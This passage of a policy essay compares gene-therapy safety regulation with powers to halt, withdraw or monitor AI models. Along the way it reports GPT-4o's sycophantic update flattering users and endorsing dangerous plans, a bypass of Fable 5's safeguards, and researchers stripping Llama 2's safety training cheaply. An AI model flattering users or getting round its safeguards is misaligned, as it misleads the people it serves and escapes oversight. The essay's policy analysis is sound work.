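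The FDA revised this advice in 2020. It now recommends up to 15 years of monitoring for gene editing and for viruses that insert themselves into the chromosomes, but only up to five for AAVs, whose genes mostly stay outside the chromosomes.

This is sensible in principle, since following every patient for 15 years costs money and many products don't need it. But the shorter period for AAVs was based on what researchers knew in 2020, when relatively few people had received large doses. A regulator who bases the length of monitoring on expected risk will also stop looking sooner for harms that nobody expects.

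Long follow-up is also hard to sustain in practice. Patients move or lose interest, and some who were treated as children refuse to take part once they grow up. A small company may run out of money long before year 15, while its patients still carry the vector.

### Tumors after Zolgensma

Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and often kills infants with the severe form. The drug is a single infusion of an AAV that delivers a working gene. The FDA approved it in May 2019, and doctors have since given it to several thousand children.

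Novartis, which makes the gene therapy Zolgensma, announced on November 5, 2026 that nine recipients had developed tumors. *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the company was responding to accounts already circulating among patient organizations. Novartis had told health authorities about each case. However, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that some families had learned of the tumors from their doctors or social media. Reporting to the regulator had worked, but it did not help parents who might have wanted their child scanned.

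The next day, the FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) described three tumors that involved GLI1, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. In two of them, laboratories found that part of the vector, including the switch meant to turn on the new gene, had inserted itself in or just before GLI1. Investigators had not explained the third tumor. The mechanism resembles the one behind the French leukemias, although scientists had chosen AAVs partly because they seldom insert themselves into a patient's DNA.

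The molecular evidence is much more informative than the count of nine cases. About one in 5,000 young American children gets cancer each year, so among 4,000 children followed for four years, about three would get it without any gene therapy. A handful of extra cases could be bad luck or the result of doctors looking harder, but neither easily explains finding the vector's switch beside a cancer gene.

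The FDA did not withdraw Zolgensma. It concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026). But it was reconsidering the plans for long-term follow-up and the label, which called the tumor risk "theoretical". It also applied its warning to Itvisma, a newer product with the same vector, though no tumors had been reported after its use. Toni Cathomen, a gene therapy researcher who had expected such tumor cases, argued in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma* (2026) that the therapy can save lives but that families must know about the tumor risk.

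The FDA was harsher with an unapproved product. In August 2026 it halted testing of RGX-121, Regenxbio's AAV treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease that can damage the brain. Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, reports that scans showed masses on the spines of five patients treated three to six years earlier. The company considered the masses probably benign, and none of the five had symptoms. The FDA had already placed the program on clinical hold in January over other safety concerns. By then it also knew of a tumor linked to vector insertion after treatment with RGX-111, another Regenxbio product.

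Without the scans, doctors would probably not have found the masses until they caused pain or weakness. Some of the five patients were also near or past the five-year mark, when the FDA's standard advice for AAVs would let follow-up end. These are reasons to monitor patients for longer, and to examine them instead of waiting for them to report symptoms.

### Narrow and broad halts

Regulators have stopped gene therapies on scales ranging from one product to dozens of trials. They have never stopped the whole field, though someone did propose it.

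On March 10, 2000, six months after Gelsinger's death, the RAC considered a petition for a temporary moratorium on trials that used viral vectors, with an exception for last-resort treatments of life-threatening illnesses. Patients and the biotechnology industry spoke against the petition, and the RAC rejected it. BIO (2000), the industry's trade association, argued that a moratorium would delay treatments without making them safer. It pointed out that some people with hemophilia, a bleeding disorder, might not qualify for the exception even though early results looked promising.

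BIO was defending its members' business, but its hemophilia example was fair, because a single exception cannot suit hundreds of trials with different diseases, doses and viruses. Its other example was the French infants whose immune systems gene therapy had "completely restored," but within three years two of the children in that trial had leukemia.

The petition's supporters therefore had a better case than the vote suggests. Viral vectors did carry a danger that nobody had yet observed, and the limit that officials placed on SCID-X1 trials in 2003 closely resembled the petition's exception for last resorts. By then, however, officials had evidence about which virus, cells and patients were involved in the danger, so they could apply the limit to the people it might protect. A moratorium in 2000 would probably not have revealed the leukemia risk, because researchers learned of it by following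 children they had treated.

| Halt | What it covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penn, January 2000 | All of one institute's human trials | Stopped trials that the FDA had not inspected |
| Proposed moratorium, March 2000 (rejected) | Viral vectors, except as a last resort | Would have stopped promising work on serious but treatable diseases |
| Retrovirus hold, January 2003 | 27 trials that altered blood-forming cells | Delayed patients with other diseases, whose risk may have been lower |
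| Elevidys, July 2025 | All US shipments of an approved product | Boys with a worsening disease had to wait |
| RGX-121, August 2026 | One company's treatment | Left untreated children waiting while those already treated seemed well |

Each time, the FDA halted the trials it thought shared a danger. At Penn that danger was the institute's poor oversight, and in 2003 it was the use of retroviruses in blood-forming cells. Narrow halts are easier to justify to patients and easier to lift, because the sponsor knows which problem it has to solve. But officials may misjudge which trials share the danger. If AAVs in general can switch on cancer genes, for instance, a hold on one company's product leaves patients in other trials exposed.

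Halting a product already on sale is harder, as the FDA found with Elevidys. Sarepta Therapeutics makes this AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. In July, news emerged that a third patient had died, a man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus.

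On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused because it saw no new danger to boys who could still walk. It agreed three days later. On July 28 the FDA said shipments for boys who could walk should resume, after concluding that the treatment had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. In November the agency limited the approval to patients who can walk and required its most prominent type of warning for the risk of liver failure.

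The eventual restriction was close to what Sarepta had already been doing, so the company's medical argument was reasonable. But its refusal to pause voluntarily still set a bad precedent. The FDA had asked for a voluntary pause because suspending a license is slower and invites a legal fight, and a request works only if companies expect something worse to follow. The FDA could have used stronger powers, and it had also frozen Sarepta's related trials, which did not require the company's agreement.

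The FDA's power over experimental products is much simpler. It can impose a clinical hold by telephone if, for example, volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk. It must then explain its reasons in writing within 30 days, and once the sponsor submits a complete response, it must answer within another 30 days.

### What developers can see after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it more closely than doctors can monitor a patient at home. Software can scan conversations for signs of cyberattacks, weapons research or suicidal thinking, and staff can investigate or close an account. But they see only the conversation, so they do not learn whether someone followed the advice, got worse after leaving the service, or moved to a competitor when the model refused. Some business customers' contracts also bar the developer from keeping their data.

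Detecting slow harms requires something closer to the FDA's 15-year plan, with researchers staying in touch with users as well as monitoring their accounts. They could recruit several thousand volunteers, ask them every year about their health, work and relationships, and record, with their permission, which models they used.

Frequent updates would undermine such a study. A child who received Zolgensma in 2020 still carries the same vector, so a tumor in 2026 can be traced to it. A person who began using a chatbot in 2023 has since used many versions, including some the developer changed without notice. If she becomes severely dependent on the chatbot in the third year, the cause might be the latest version, an earlier one or all three years of use. Even a perfect study would often produce results only after the developer had retired the model.

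Developers could partly fix this by leaving a small random group of users on the old version for a few months after each update, except when the update fixes a dangerous flaw. One percent of 200 million users is 2 million people, enough to detect fairly small differences in how often conversations turn to self-harm. Developers should also keep the weights of retired models so investigators can test them if harm is reported late. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve every model it had released publicly.

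Neither measure can detect a harm that all versions share. To detect one, researchers would have to compare people who use chatbots with people who do not, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Regulators should expect good evidence about the effects of particular updates and much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use.

### Withdrawing a bad update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed foolish or dangerous plans, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Three days after the update, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and it finished in about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, more people than any medical recall could have reached that quickly.

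The company's explanation is useful to anyone designing a stopping rule. OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and it thought this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would treat such behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release.

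The episode shows that a developer can reverse an update, but it is a poor test of detection because flattery is easy to notice. Thousands of people posted examples within days. A subtler change, such as slightly worse medical advice, might have stayed in place for months. Restoring the old version helps only if that version is safe, and people suing OpenAI have complained about GPT-4o's behavior more generally.

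Withdrawing a model can also upset the people it is supposed to protect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored access for paying customers within days. A regulator who orders a withdrawal should plan for users who depend on the model, just as doctors plan how to take a patient off a drug.

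### The order against Fable 5

The US government had no established procedure when it ordered a halt to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without bypassing safeguards.

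The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." This is why reports conflicted about what the government had banned.

The controls ended on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. A clinical hold also takes effect at once, but the sponsor then receives written reasons. Without written reasons for the controls, outsiders could not judge whether the government had prevented serious attacks or cut off customers for 18 days over a minor weakness. Other developers could not learn what to avoid.

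### Legal powers to stop a model

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Where necessary, it can request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

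This resembles the FDA's request to Sarepta, except that the penalty for refusing is set in advance. However, it applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could still help someone elsewhere attack a French hospital.

American officials have relied on export controls and private requests, neither of which Congress designed for halting an unsafe model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

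Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $14 million a day, so the larger fine would exceed its daily revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, the fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay it rather than obey.

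The bill's main weakness is its trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that this means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Models do minor things of that kind all the time. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so its scope would depend almost entirely on rules that do not yet exist. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

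Gene therapy suggests that the law could list the grounds for a halt, let officials act immediately, and require written reasons and a prompt decision on the developer's reply. The law could also let officials stop one dangerous function, such as a model's ability to run code without supervision, before stopping the whole model. Developers would have to build these narrower controls beforehand, since Anthropic could not improvise one in June. Officials should also be able to halt tests inside a company, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test, not a released product.

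The FRONTIER Act would mainly give officials information, through public reports and outside audits. The Kill Switch Act would give them the power to order a halt, and each would be more useful with the other. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January unless it acts first.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults favored a pause. The RAC's reasons for rejecting a moratorium apply only partly here. The RAC could wait for evidence about particular vectors because each accident would injure only a few people. If the first serious failure of an AI model could kill thousands, waiting for it would be indefensible. But a pause in one country would not bind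 developers elsewhere. It would also need a stated purpose, such as developing a specified test, or nobody would know when to end it.

### Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

None of these powers can retrieve an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights, because they can copy them, run them offline and pass them on. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but the model kept circulating.

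Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer can publish a safer version later, but someone who wants the dangerous one has no reason to switch. Like Gelsinger's infusion, an open-weight release can't be undone, but it can spread to many people, while the vector stayed in one person's body.

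Open weights also have advantages for safety and users. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and its behavior does not change unless the user changes it. A business that relied on an open-weight model would not have lost it overnight in June.

Because developers can't recall a model once its weights are public, the checks before release matter more and should test different things. Testers can evaluate a closed model with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, they should measure what it can do without safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them. OpenAI did a version of this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for high risk.

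A developer could also offer a new model through its own service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. That would restore some of the value of a staged trial, since the developer could still withdraw the model during the first stage. It would not reveal every problem, because determined attackers might wait for the weights.

The federal framework does not review American open-weight models before release, and even if it did, it would miss the many strong ones from China. The AI Security Institute estimates that recent open models are only about four to seven months behind closed ones, so a country that halts a dangerous closed model may gain little more time than that before an open model can do much the same.

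### Applying the five conditions

| Condition for borrowing the rule | Model on the developer's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk are known and can refuse | Users mostly can, bystanders cannot | Nobody has a full list of users, and bystanders cannot refuse |
| The product is defined and stable | It changes often, but the developer can record each version | Each release is fixed, but users alter their own copies |
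| Someone can notice harm and trace it | Often for attacks, seldom for slow harm to users | Mostly only if a victim finds out |
| Someone can limit and reverse exposure | Yes, within hours or days | Only before release |
| An authority has information and power | Yes in the EU, only partly in the United States | Over the developer, but not over the copies |

Of the powers used in medicine, halting carries over best to closed AI models, because a developer can withdraw a model from every user, whereas doctors could not remove a vector from their patients. Long-term monitoring carries over much less well. The FDA found late tumors because patients kept the same vector for years and doctors knew who they were. AI regulators will have neither advantage unless developers record which version each person used. The power to halt also depends on monitoring, because an official who can't reliably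 detect slow harm would halt a model only after harms that everyone can see.
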